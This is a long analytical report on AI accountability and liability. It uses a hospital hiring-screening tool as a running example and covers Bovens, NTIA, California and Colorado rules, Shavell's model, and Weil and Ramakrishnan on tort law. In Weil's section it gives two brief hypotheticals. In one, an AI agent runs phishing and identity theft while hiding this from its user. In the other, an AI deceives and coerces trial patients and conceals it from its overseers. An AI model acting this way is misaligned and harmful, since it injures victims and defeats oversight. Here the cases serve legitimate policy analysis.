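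Kun presents this audit as accountability done well, although he notes that the auditors reached their judgement without debating it with the company and that publication was the only sanction. The audit narrowly meets Bovens's definition, since Bovens accepts voluntary audits and a bad report could hurt a company that markets its product to employers as fair. If the contract had allowed pymetrics to keep the findings secret, the same work would have been verification but not accountability.

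### Retrospective about what?

Bovens also writes that accountability is "in nature retrospective", which seems to support the separatists. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, published by Cambridge University Press, likewise states that accountability "basically takes place ex post", even if a forum monitors an actor at work.

Whether accountability can begin before release depends on which event must precede it. Bovens's definition requires conduct to explain and does not mention harm. By the time of the release review, the engineers have chosen the data, trained the model, failed one version and passed another. The committee is judging finished work, even though the hospital has not yet scored any applicants. The review therefore comes after the conduct but before the release and any harm.

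Bovens notes that ministers may have to justify their positions to a parliamentary committee before they travel to a meeting in Brussels, and change them if the committee is unconvinced. He gives Denmark's committee as an example of an active one. This resembles the part of the review in which the head of engineering defends the plan to sell the tool. Bovens still recommends keeping accountability and policy making separate in analysis, and he classes consultation as something else again. If the developer invited nursing assistants to comment on the design, in keeping with the Carnegie Mellon memo, it might build a better tool. But it would not owe them a justification, and they could not impose consequences on it if they disliked the result.

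Kun links accountability to prevention more closely than Leslie's guidance does. His account includes the usual request for information, discussion, judgement and sanction, then adds a step in which the developer updates the AI system. He argues that punishment and reward are only tools for improving future conduct. A change can also come before any judgement. If a committee member asks how the tool treats applicants over fifty and nobody knows, the engineers may find out without waiting for a refusal. Kun is nevertheless as firm as Bovens about consequences: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." His model is Magna Carta, under which any four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, with soldiers to back the demand.

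### The American chain from information to consequences

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked the public 34 questions about AI accountability. In response, the trade association SIIA (2023) asked whether accountability was the same as "responsible AI" and whether it included enforcement, liability and redress. The NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 of them from individuals. Industry wrote nearly half of the roughly 175 comments from organisations.

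The agency answered in its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) that accountability is "a chain of inputs linked to consequences". Documentation, disclosure and access to systems allow independent evaluators to do their work. Their findings then reach those who can act on them, which are courts, regulators and the market according to NTIA's *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024). For the screening tool, an outside auditor would learn from the developer's card which jobs the developer had tested and find that porters were missing. The hospital could then refuse to renew its contract until the developer tested them.

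This makes verification part of accountability but keeps the two distinct. Goodman writes that "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable", and the same must be true of a bias test that nobody outside the engineering team sees. The process can also fail at the start. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) reports that commenters named lack of access to AI system components as one of the chief barriers, and an auditor who cannot run the screening tool has little to pass on to a court.

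NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) collects commenters' reasons for continuing checks throughout a system's life. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that audits before deployment may miss how a system behaves once people use it in a particular setting. ARC, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wanted evaluators to look beyond the uses a developer intends and try the tools users could obtain, including further training of the model. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, preferred to concentrate oversight on deployers because it believed they make the decisions that matter most to society.

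The agency concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable, according to their roles, with the developer telling the deployer what the system is for and the deployer reporting back on changes and actual effects. In the hospital's case, the developer did its part if its card restricted the tool to nursing assistants. The hospital should have told the developer in June that it was about to use the tool to score porters, and the developer could then have objected before the first porter applied.

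Goodman recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluation of some high-risk systems, both before and after release. A March 2026 update to Werner (2024), *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications*, notes that the Trump administration has since taken AI policy in a different direction. Goodman's report focuses mostly on information and evaluation, and treats the design of liability rules as largely beyond its scope. This is a large omission, because the report's own theory holds that information and evaluation produce accountability only when consequences follow.

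### One test result, two uses

If a check made in February is recorded, people can still use it in September. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records *from* a system, which show what it did, and records *about* a system, which show how people commissioned, built, tested and monitored it. The bias-test report on the screening tool is a record about the system.

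Suppose the release committee meets in February. Its members read a report showing that the original version failed the bias test because it rewarded uninterrupted employment, and that the retrained version passed with a ratio of 0.90. One member asks whether using total years of experience might reintroduce the same bias. The engineers have checked and found that it does, but only slightly. The committee approves the tool for nursing assistants, and the developer releases it on 1 March.

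In September a woman the hospital rejected for a porter's job complains of discrimination, and her lawyer obtains the report. The developer can use it to show that it looked for bias, found some, removed it and tested again. Her lawyer can use the same two pages to argue that the developer had known since February that its model was prone to penalising career gaps, yet tested it on only one job and did nothing to stop customers using it for others.

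When a woman complains about her low score, a test from before release may be the best evidence available of whether the developer and the hospital took reasonable care. The separatists are still right that a rate of 0.90 cannot explain why she got that score.

California has written this second use into its employment discrimination rules. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) announced the rules, which took effect on 1 October 2025. Under the rules, as quoted in Foley & Lardner's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI*, evidence of anti-bias testing, "or the lack of evidence", is relevant to a claim. The quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing are also relevant, as are its results and the response to them.

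If the hospital were in California, its defence would be mixed. The February test was fairly recent and its result was good, and the engineers had responded properly to the earlier failure. But the test's scope was poor because the sample included no porters' CVs. A court would scrutinise the hospital's own monitoring in the same way. The hospital's analyst computed the ratio of 0.63 in the first week of July, so the court would want to know whether the head of recruitment suspended the tool that week or in October.

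California makes the absence of testing relevant as well as test results, because employers would have a reason not to test if only the results counted. Mondaq's *California's New AI and Automated Decision Rules* warns employers that not testing "may itself become part of the plaintiff's case". Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* describes the effect in its headline. Audits aren't required, but an employer that hasn't done one will have to explain why. An engineer who knows the rule is therefore writing for a possible judge as well as the release committee. This supports Leslie's position better than his own arguments do, because the care an organisation takes before any harm becomes part of what a court later judges.

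### What someone must have logged

None of this works unless the records exist. To answer the woman's complaint properly, an investigator would need most of the following:

| Record | Likely holder | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Her CV, and the text the tool extracted from it | Hospital; developer for the extracted text | Whether the tool read the CV correctly |
| Model version, settings and any prompt used that day | Developer | Which system scored her |
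| Her score, the cut-off and any later adjustment | Hospital and developer | Whether the score decided the outcome |
| The recruiter's action and reason | Hospital | Whether a person considered her |
| Test reports on every version, including failures | Developer | What the developer knew, and when |
| Choices of data and features, with names and reasons | Developer | Whether the engineers took care |
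| Release minutes and conditions | Developer | Whether the approval covered porters |
| Suppliers of other components | Developer | Who else may hold evidence |
| Monthly ratios and the response to them | Hospital | When the hospital could have acted |

Software can save scores and version numbers automatically, but recording reasons takes more work because a person has to write them down at the time. Written reasons also help with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A court can avoid this problem by holding the whole company to account, and a release committee can avoid it by questioning the head of engineering. Bovens considers it morally better to judge individuals on what they actually contributed, but nobody can do that if the file attributes the choice of features only to "the team".

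California employers must now keep applications, selection criteria and data from automated decisions for at least four years, up from two. Most complaints will surface in that time, but employers will also hold rejected applicants' personal information for that long. Chappidi and colleagues warn about such side effects of "accountability capture", their term for the way organisations rearrange their work so that they can record it. Their survey of 100 practitioners found that record-keeping was widespread, that internal and external demands for records conflicted, and that some employees resisted the practices imposed on them. An engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read a meeting's minutes may raise her doubts outside the meeting, where they won't be recorded. Using checks as later evidence could therefore make people less candid during them.

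### When the hospital must answer and the developer has the evidence

The table divides the evidence between two organisations, but the woman's complaint goes to the hospital, which rejected her. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, say this situation is common. They argue that EU law is becoming clearer about which organisation has the legal duty, but the one that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect an outside AI service to their own software often log its inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration, thresholds or subsequent processing. Suppliers also update and replace their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

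Suppose the developer runs the screening tool on its own servers and replaced the June model in July. In September the head of recruitment can find the woman's CV, her score of 58 and a recruiter's note reading "below cut-off", but cannot rerun the June model and never knew which features it relied on. The developer says that it did not keep the old version and that its test reports are confidential. In Bovens's terms, the hospital has to answer to the forum but cannot explain the score. The developer might once have been able to explain it, but no one has required it to appear before the forum.

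Kun describes a real case of this kind, in which the Houston school district used a company's proprietary software to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and relied on the ratings for decisions ranging from merit pay to dismissal. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced a rating. The district stopped using it about a decade after introducing it, following a legal challenge by the teachers. An employer that cannot explain a rating should not dismiss people because of it, whatever the supplier's tests showed.

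Rejected job applicants usually know less than the hospital does. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) quotes the Center for Democracy & Technology's warning that they may not know whether an employer used AI, and so may lack the facts to begin a claim. A proposed EU law on AI liability would have let courts order developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, according to VinciWorks' *AI in the dock*, but the European Commission withdrew it. The AI Act's requirements for logs, documentation and information for deployers would help once they apply to hiring tools in December 2027.

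Until then the hospital's best protection is its contract. It can require the developer to put a version number on every score, give notice of updates, hand over its test reports, and keep old versions for as long as applicants can bring claims. It should ask for these terms before signing, while the developer still wants the sale. A large hospital group could probably get most of them, but a care home with thirty staff would have to accept the standard contract or go without the product.

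### Checks without consequences

Critics worry that calling every check "accountability" hides the fact that no one will face consequences. Several commenters made this point to NTIA. The Cordell Institute for Policy in Medicine & Law called transparency requirements and checks for bias "AI half-measures" that are necessary but not sufficient. The Future Society, a think tank, warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an outside audit to escape liability. Kun reports a related concern among researchers about "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to look accountable when they are not.

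The label "accountability framework" can harm buyers by misleading them about liability. A hospital board that hears its supplier has one may assume that the supplier will pay if the tool discriminates. If the contract excludes liability, the board is wrong, and the supplier has little reason to correct the mistake.

Leslie's guidance is open to this objection because neither answerability nor auditability, as he defines them, includes consequences. An engineering team could explain its decisions, keep complete records and still ignore every criticism. Bovens's definition addresses this by requiring anyone who uses it to name the forum and the possible consequence before calling a check accountability. A release review qualifies if the committee can block the release. The analyst's monthly ratio does not qualify if nobody has to respond to it, and neither does a card on the developer's website.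 On this view, which is narrower than Leslie's and more defensible, verification is part of accountability only when someone with power over the developer or the deployer can demand the results and act on them.

This view leaves open whose interests the forum protects. Bovens observes that different forums want different information and apply different standards, so satisfying one does not mean satisfying another. The members of the release committee work for the developer. They may question the engineers severely and still care more about the launch date than about porters, whom no customer has mentioned yet. The engineers would then be accountable to the company without the company being accountable to the applicants. Kun's stated aim is AI that is accountable "to those who are affected by it", and an internal review cannot achieve this alone, since applicants have no seat on the committee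 and no power over it. They depend on courts and regulators, which mostly hear from them after the harm. A regulator could examine the tool on their behalf before anyone sells it, but under the EU's rules for hiring tools the developer will carry out that examination itself.

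## Liability after harm or required checks before release

A government can try to protect the women who applied to be porters by making someone pay when the screening tool treats them unlawfully, or by making the developer check the tool before selling it. Many industries face both. A car maker has to meet safety standards and can still face a lawsuit when the brakes fail. Lawyers and economists disagree about which approach AI policy should mainly rely on. They argue largely over questions that the Harvard economist Steven Shavell set out in the early 1980s about ordinary accidents.

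### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compared liability with safety rules that apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. He concluded that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party is likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

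Liability leaves safety decisions to the person creating the risk, so it works well when that person knows the most about it. Shavell's example is someone cutting down a tree in his garden. No official could know as much as he does about the chance of the tree hitting the neighbour's garage. Required procedures are better suited to pasteurising milk, because the right method is easy to find out and much the same for every dairy.

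A company with $40m loses the same $40m whether it causes $50m of harm or $5bn, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger harm. A company may also escape a lawsuit because nobody can trace the harm to its source, the harm appears years later, or it is spread across so many people that none of them finds it worth suing.

Shavell thought liability had lower running costs than inspection because courts get involved only after someone suffers harm, while inspectors have to visit safe factories too. If reasonable care removed a danger entirely, the threat of liability would cost nothing to maintain.

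Whether the conditions favor liability or required checks depends on the AI system. The table applies them to the screening tool and to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models).

| Condition | Favours liability when | Screening tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The developer knows more than a regulator | Developer knows the model, hospital knows the jobs | Developer knows most, but may not know enough |
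| Ability to pay | The developer can cover the worst harm | Probably can | Could not cover a catastrophe |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can find out and prove what happened | Poor, since applicants seldom know software scored them | Good for a conspicuous accident, poor for scattered harm |
| Running costs | Harm is rare and checking is expensive | One test can cover thousands of applicants | Expert testing is expensive, but there are few developers |

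The case for checking the screening tool before release rests mainly on the third row, and the case for checking the frontier model rests mainly on the second. People who favour required checks for AI in general often have only one of these problems in mind, but the two need different remedies. Telling applicants that software scored them would help with hiring tools, but it would not help when a developer is too small to pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

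### What a precaution is worth to the developer

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put the second and third conditions into a formula. A firm spends *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as spending rises, and an accident does harm worth *h*. The best level of spending for society as a whole is the one that minimises

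*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

A firm that responds only to liability minimises something smaller:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *A*)

Here *q* is the probability that the firm has to answer for the harm in court, given that harm has occurred. *A* is the value of the firm's assets, and min(*h*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. (Shavell calls the assets *y*, and assumes that a victim who sues will win. If some valid claims fail, *q* should be the chance that a claim is both brought and won.)

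For a single precaution that costs *c* and lowers the chance of harm by Δ*p*, the developer compares the cost with what it expects to save in payments to victims. It takes the precaution if

*c* < *q* × Δ*p* × min(*h*, *A*)

Society gains whenever *c* is less than Δ*p* × *h*.

Suppose a check costs $1m and cuts the chance of a $100m harm from 2% to 0.5%. The reduction in probability, Δ*p*, is 0.015, so the check prevents 0.015 × $100m, or $1.5m, of expected harm and is worth doing. But a developer that could pay only $40m would save just $0.6m in expected liability, so it would skip the check. A developer that could pay in full would also skip it if only half of valid claims succeeded, because it would save $0.75m. With both problems, the saving drops to $0.3m. Liability alone would justify the check if the developer had at least about $67m in assets and was certain to lose in court, or if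 it could pay in full and had at least a two-thirds chance of losing.

The screening tool shows how small *q* can get. Suppose the fault in the porters' scores reaches all the developer's customers and costs 1,000 women $5,000 each in lost pay, or $5m in total. A $30,000 test on porters' CVs would lower the chance of this from 30% to 10%, preventing $1m of expected harm. If one woman in fifty finds out, sues and wins, the developer pays for only 2% of the harm, so the test saves it $20,000, less than the test costs. Liability therefore gives the developer too little reason to run the test, even if it can pay every claim in full.

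The formula omits much that influences companies. The developer may want to keep the hospital's business, its engineers may care about the applicants, and a newspaper story may cost more than a judgment. Courts also sometimes hold developers liable for harm they did not cause, and a developer that expects this may be too cautious. The formula therefore measures only the incentive that liability creates, and the other pressures need separate evidence.

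### Why Shavell recommended using both

Regulators have a different weakness in Shavell's model. They can't see how dangerous each firm is, so they set one standard for everyone. In his example, an accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm, with every amount in that range equally common. The chance of an accident is *e*^(−*x*/10), where *x* is the number of dollars the firm spends on care, so each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. Ideally, the least dangerous firm would spend about $69 and the most dangerous about $92. A regulator who knows only that the average harm is $55,000 would make every firm spend $86.12, which is too much for the safer firms and too little for the more dangerous ones.

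Shavell then compared this standard with liability for firms of different means.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better if used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, the best policy is to combine required checks with liability. The regulator sets a modest minimum, which binds only the firms that would do least harm, and fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous firms exceed it. In the last row, adding liability achieves nothing because it is too weak to make any firm do more than the regulator requires. In general, the less effective liability is, the stricter the required checks should be.

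Shavell also considered a regulator who knows something about the risk that firms don't. If firms underestimate a danger, liability will not make them careful enough, because they respond to the risk they believe in. A government with classified information about biological weapons might know more than an AI developer in this way. More often the developer will know more, or could if it chose to look. Shavell takes what firms know about the harm they might do as given, but an AI developer has to investigate. Two American law professors, Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan, disagree mainly about whether liability encourages developers to do so.

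### Weil's case for liability

Ramakrishnan, van der Merwe and Anderljung (2024) argued that tort law, under which people sue over injuries, should play a subsidiary part in governing frontier AI, mostly filling gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that developers take too many risks because other people bear them, and that the direct remedy is to make the developers pay. He wrote that carbon emissions call for a tax because a ton of carbon is easy to measure but can't be linked to a particular flood. With AI, he argued, the risk of each decision is hard to measure in advance, but the resulting harm should often be traceable.

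*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that rules made before any harm occurs require some agreement about how large the risk is, while liability does not. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI threatens human survival or poses very little risk. Under liability, developers will pay for the injuries their models cause, so a developer that is right about its model being safe will pay nothing.

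Weil also thinks liability can reward care beyond what any rule requires, provided it is strict. Under negligence, if an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to ask whether AI companies followed established safety practices, but not whether they should have built a certain kind of system at all. A strictly liable developer has to weigh that decision too, and has a reason to look for safety methods that regulators haven't thought of.

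Finally, he argues that developers invest too little in protecting people who are not their customers because those people, unlike customers, cannot respond to harm from an AI product by switching to a competitor. This argument fits the hospital's applicants well, since they are not the developer's customers.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to put part of this into law. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest method is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. He writes that under existing law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution the developer should have taken, which may be impossible. The bill would make the developer pay if a human who behaved like the agent would have committed a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that modified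 the model intended or could have foreseen the conduct.

The companion bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), shows how limited the proposal was. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100m, to certain costly modifications of them, and to products that incorporate them. It protected only non-users and excluded defamation. If a tort depended on a state of mind, a court would presume that the AI system had the same state of mind as a person who acted the same way, unless the developer persuaded the court otherwise. The developer could avoid liability by showing that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or that it had only failed at its task in a way that would not be wrongful if a person did the same.

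Under the bill, the developer is therefore liable if the model behaves worse than a careful human would, however careful the developer was. If the model behaves as well as a careful human, the developer pays nothing, even if a little more work would have made the model much safer. This loses some of the incentive for extra care that Weil wants from strict liability, but courts know how to judge whether behavior met the standard of a careful human.

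It would probably not help the women who applied to be porters, even if the screening tool ran on a model large enough to qualify. The hospital could reasonably have foreseen trouble when it used the tool for a job the tool had not been tested on, and unequal shortlisting may break discrimination law without being a tort or a crime.

A Senate committee held SB 358 for further study in March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). A successor, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), dropped the computing threshold and the restriction to non-users. It also made both defences absolute, even against claims under existing law, which could leave some victims worse off than they are now. A committee held H 8052 for further study in March 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

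### Paying for a disaster that did not happen

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a harm larger than the developer can pay for. In the formula, min(*h*, *A*) stops rising once *h* reaches *A*, the most the developer can pay. He proposes charging developers for near misses through punitive damages, which they would pay on top of compensation.

He imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10m. A jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn. That risk has an expected cost of $2bn, which would be divided among the participants, giving each a further $20m.

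The sum correctly measures the risk, but the developer bears all of that risk only if a near miss is certain to reach court. If only one such release in ten leads to a lawsuit, the developer expects to pay $200m for a $2bn risk, and the award would have to be ten times larger to make up the difference. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if warnings of this kind are unlikely. Most developers also could not pay $2bn, so their assets would again limit what they pay.

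Weil proposes compulsory insurance to deal with this. A developer would need more cover the more dangerous its model's abilities were, and could release the model only if an insurer sold it a policy or investors supplied the capital. An insurer would charge for the risk from the day of release, before anyone was hurt. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. In effect, the insurer checks the model before release and loses money if it underestimates the risk. But insurers' assets are also limited, and none could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

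The law is also an obstacle, because American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages and are reluctant to let those awards greatly exceed compensatory damages. Weil believes state courts could change this but would prefer that legislatures do it, since developers respond to the liability they expect and court decisions may come too late. He also lists harms that lawsuits handle badly under any rules, including election disinformation and the way one company's release can make a rival rush.

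### Ramakrishnan and the developer who would rather not know

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects tort law to govern most frontier model development for now, because there are few binding rules on it. Courts are already hearing claims over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Ramakrishnan argues for negligence over Weil's strict liability, partly because negligence takes better account of the benefits that AI brings to people who never pay the developer for them.

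He would have courts extend it in two ways. Developers would owe compensation for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. And when a model does something close to an intentional tort or a crime, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Weil's phishing victims could reach a jury under this rule, but they would get nothing if the jury found that the developer had been careful, whereas SB 358 would have compensated them.

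He objects to relying on liability mainly because it can discourage developers from investigating the dangers of their models and from disclosing what they find. Society depends heavily on those developers to discover the dangers. He concludes that liability after harm, used alone, is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, where a $100m harm has a 2% chance of occurring, can pay in full. Its engineers suspect a fault but have not investigated. Without an investigation, victims will struggle to prove that the model caused their losses, and only 30% of valid claims will succeed. A $100,000 study would confirm the fault and identify a $1m repair that cuts the chance of harm to 0.5%. It would also produce a report that victims' lawyers could obtain, and 90% of valid claims would then succeed.

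| | No study | Study and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's spending | $0 | $1.1m |
| Expected payments to victims | $0.6m | $0.45m |
| Developer's total cost | $0.6m | $1.55m |
| Expected harm to victims | $2m | $0.5m |
| Spending plus expected harm | $2m | $1.6m |

Once the report exists, the repair pays for itself, because it saves the developer $1.35m in expected payments. But the developer decides whether there will be a report, and it is $0.95m better off without one, while society would be $0.4m better off with one. Liability here depends on evidence that would come from the developer, which is also the party that has to pay.

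The numbers are invented, and different ones would reverse the result. A developer that expects to lose in court anyway should want to find its faults early. The worry is most serious when the danger is new and outsiders would not know where to look, as Ramakrishnan says of frontier AI. He doubts that any change to liability rules could adequately solve the problem. He wants government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce their models' risks.

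### Can an outsider do better?

The strict liability Weil favors partly solves the disclosure problem. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, so a developer would gain nothing by avoiding evidence of it. But the developer would still gain by avoiding evidence that its model caused the harm. The punitive damages Weil proposes also depend on how dangerous the model was, so a victim's lawyer would be quick to request any internal report on its dangers.

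Under California's employment rules, a failure to test can count against an employer. If courts treated frontier developers the same way, developers would have less reason to stay ignorant of their systems' dangers. But a judge can notice a missing test only if somebody has already thought of the danger it would check for. The need to test hiring tools for unequal treatment of women is well known, whereas a frontier developer might be the only organisation able to discover that a particular kind of test was needed.

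Weil argues against required checks on the grounds that government agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that train them, and that rules are good at spreading known safety practices but poor at prompting new ones. Nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably safe, so no agency can write rules that would ensure it. Any regulator must estimate the size of a risk before deciding how strict to be, whereas a jury makes the same estimate after a failure has revealed something about the system.

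This is a good argument against a detailed rulebook but a weaker one against Ramakrishnan's proposal. An outside expert can insist that the developer look for a danger, and can read the results, without knowing how to make a model safe. The expert could also act before the first serious injury, which matters because a jury's better information is of little use if it comes from the catastrophe itself.

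Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree less than their titles suggest, because once Weil adds compulsory insurance, both want someone outside the company to examine a dangerous model before release. Weil's examiner would be an insurer with money at stake, but it might see only what the developer shows it. Ramakrishnan's would have legal powers to obtain evidence but less to lose from approving a bad model. Weil's case seems stronger for harms that a developer could pay for and victims could prove. Where either condition fails badly, the incentive he relies on fails too, and some legally backed examination looks necessary.

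### The cost to innovation

Others fear that either policy will burden companies with little benefit. Weil's 2025 article is a reply to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, who supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. According to Weil, Frazier argues that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers, and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply such rules consistently. Frazier also argues that it is too early to rely on tort law because norms around AI are still forming.

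Weil answers that the basic elements of negligence vary little between states, and that strict liability imposes no compliance duties that could vary. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still build it even if they have to pay for the harm it does. Where AI benefits people who don't pay for it, he would rather have governments reward developers with grants, tax credits or prizes than let developers leave their victims uncompensated. He adds that, for the same reduction in risk, prescriptive rules would hold back innovation at least as much as liability would, since some rules will be too strict and others too lax.

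The reply on victims is persuasive, but it assumes that courts get most cases right. A developer facing unpredictable juries might drop a useful product whose real risks are small. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung also worried that strict liability could hinder innovation.

Frazier's point about small developers applies more to required checks than to liability. A $1m check is a trivial expense for a company with revenue of $1bn but may put one with revenue of $2m out of business. Liability weighs less on a small company, which can lose only what it has, so Shavell's model predicts that it will take too little care. Compulsory insurance would remove that difference by making the small company pay for the whole risk, and some small companies would then close. Whether their closure is a loss depends on how dangerous their products were.

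### Colorado drops the duty of care

The Colorado AI Act, passed in 2024, combined the two approaches. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems and required yearly impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* recounts. If the state's attorney general brought a case, a company that had completed its assessments and met the Act's other requirements could have asked the court, as part of its defence, to presume that it had taken reasonable care.

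The Act never took effect. The governor had doubts when he signed it, businesses lobbied against it, and Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block it. In May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to start, the governor signed a replacement. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" and told CBS News (2026) that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of" his time.

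The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes the earlier law's duty of care and impact assessments. Developers of tools that materially influence important decisions must tell deployers the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, kinds of training data and known limitations, and give them instructions for use, monitoring and human review. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain the tool's part in it. The person can then ask for the tool's name, version number and developer, correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

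In Shavell's terms, Colorado has dropped a required check but kept the measures that raise *q*, the probability of a lawsuit after harm. A rejected applicant who learns which tool scored her has a much better chance of bringing a claim. She would have to sue under existing discrimination law, because only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

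In such a claim, the court divides fault between developer and deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Suppose the hospital is in Colorado and uses the tool for porters again in June 2027. The law exempts hospitals from most of its duties towards patients, but not from those towards job applicants. If the developer's card, sales material and contract all restricted the tool to nursing assistants, the hospital alone would be responsible for using it for porters. If the developer's salesperson had recommended it for porters, the developer could share responsibility.

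Documentation therefore still affects liability, but how the developer described the tool's use matters more than how carefully it tested the tool. This gives developers a reason to state limits clearly, which helps a hospital that reads the card, but also a reason to define the intended use narrowly and avoid asking what customers are doing. The new law also generally voids contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's own discrimination, although a developer that supplied the required documents may keep such a clause for uses it never intended. Complying with the new law is no defence to a claim under any other law.

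The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, a date Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) confirmed on 20 November. Enforcement could start later, because a court order stops the attorney general from acting on violations of the old law or its replacement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Until 2030, the attorney general must also give companies 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

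Even this lighter law has drawn complaints about cost. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that parts of the attorney general's October draft exceeded the statute and required things companies could not feasibly do. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw considered this too vague to plan around. He also objected that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost businesses. That criticism is fair, and it applies to much of this debate, since people on every side assert costs and benefits that nobody has measured.

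### The European directive and Anthropic's draft

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It replaces one from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product regardless of how much care it took. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, so it does not cover the version of the screening tool released in March 2026.

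The directive connects liability with earlier checks through the rules of evidence. If a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that it was defective. Once the AI Act's high-risk requirements start to apply, a court could use this presumption against a developer that ignored them. A court can still find a product defective even if the developer followed the rules.

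A court can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. This addresses concealment but cannot produce a study that nobody carried out. The directive gives manufacturers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The defence depends on what could have been known, so a developer cannot rely on having chosen not to look. For a frontier model, what could have been known may be hard to separate from what the developer chose to investigate, since much of it depends on tests that only the developer can run.

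None of this helps the porters much, because the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data. Discrimination or lost wages alone do not qualify, so applicants in the EU would still rely on employment law. The directive would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system much more.

In the United States, Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill that relies more on evaluation and court orders. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's report that month, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic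 admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Whether states remain free to pass liability laws like the one Weil proposed in Rhode Island could depend on the new wording.

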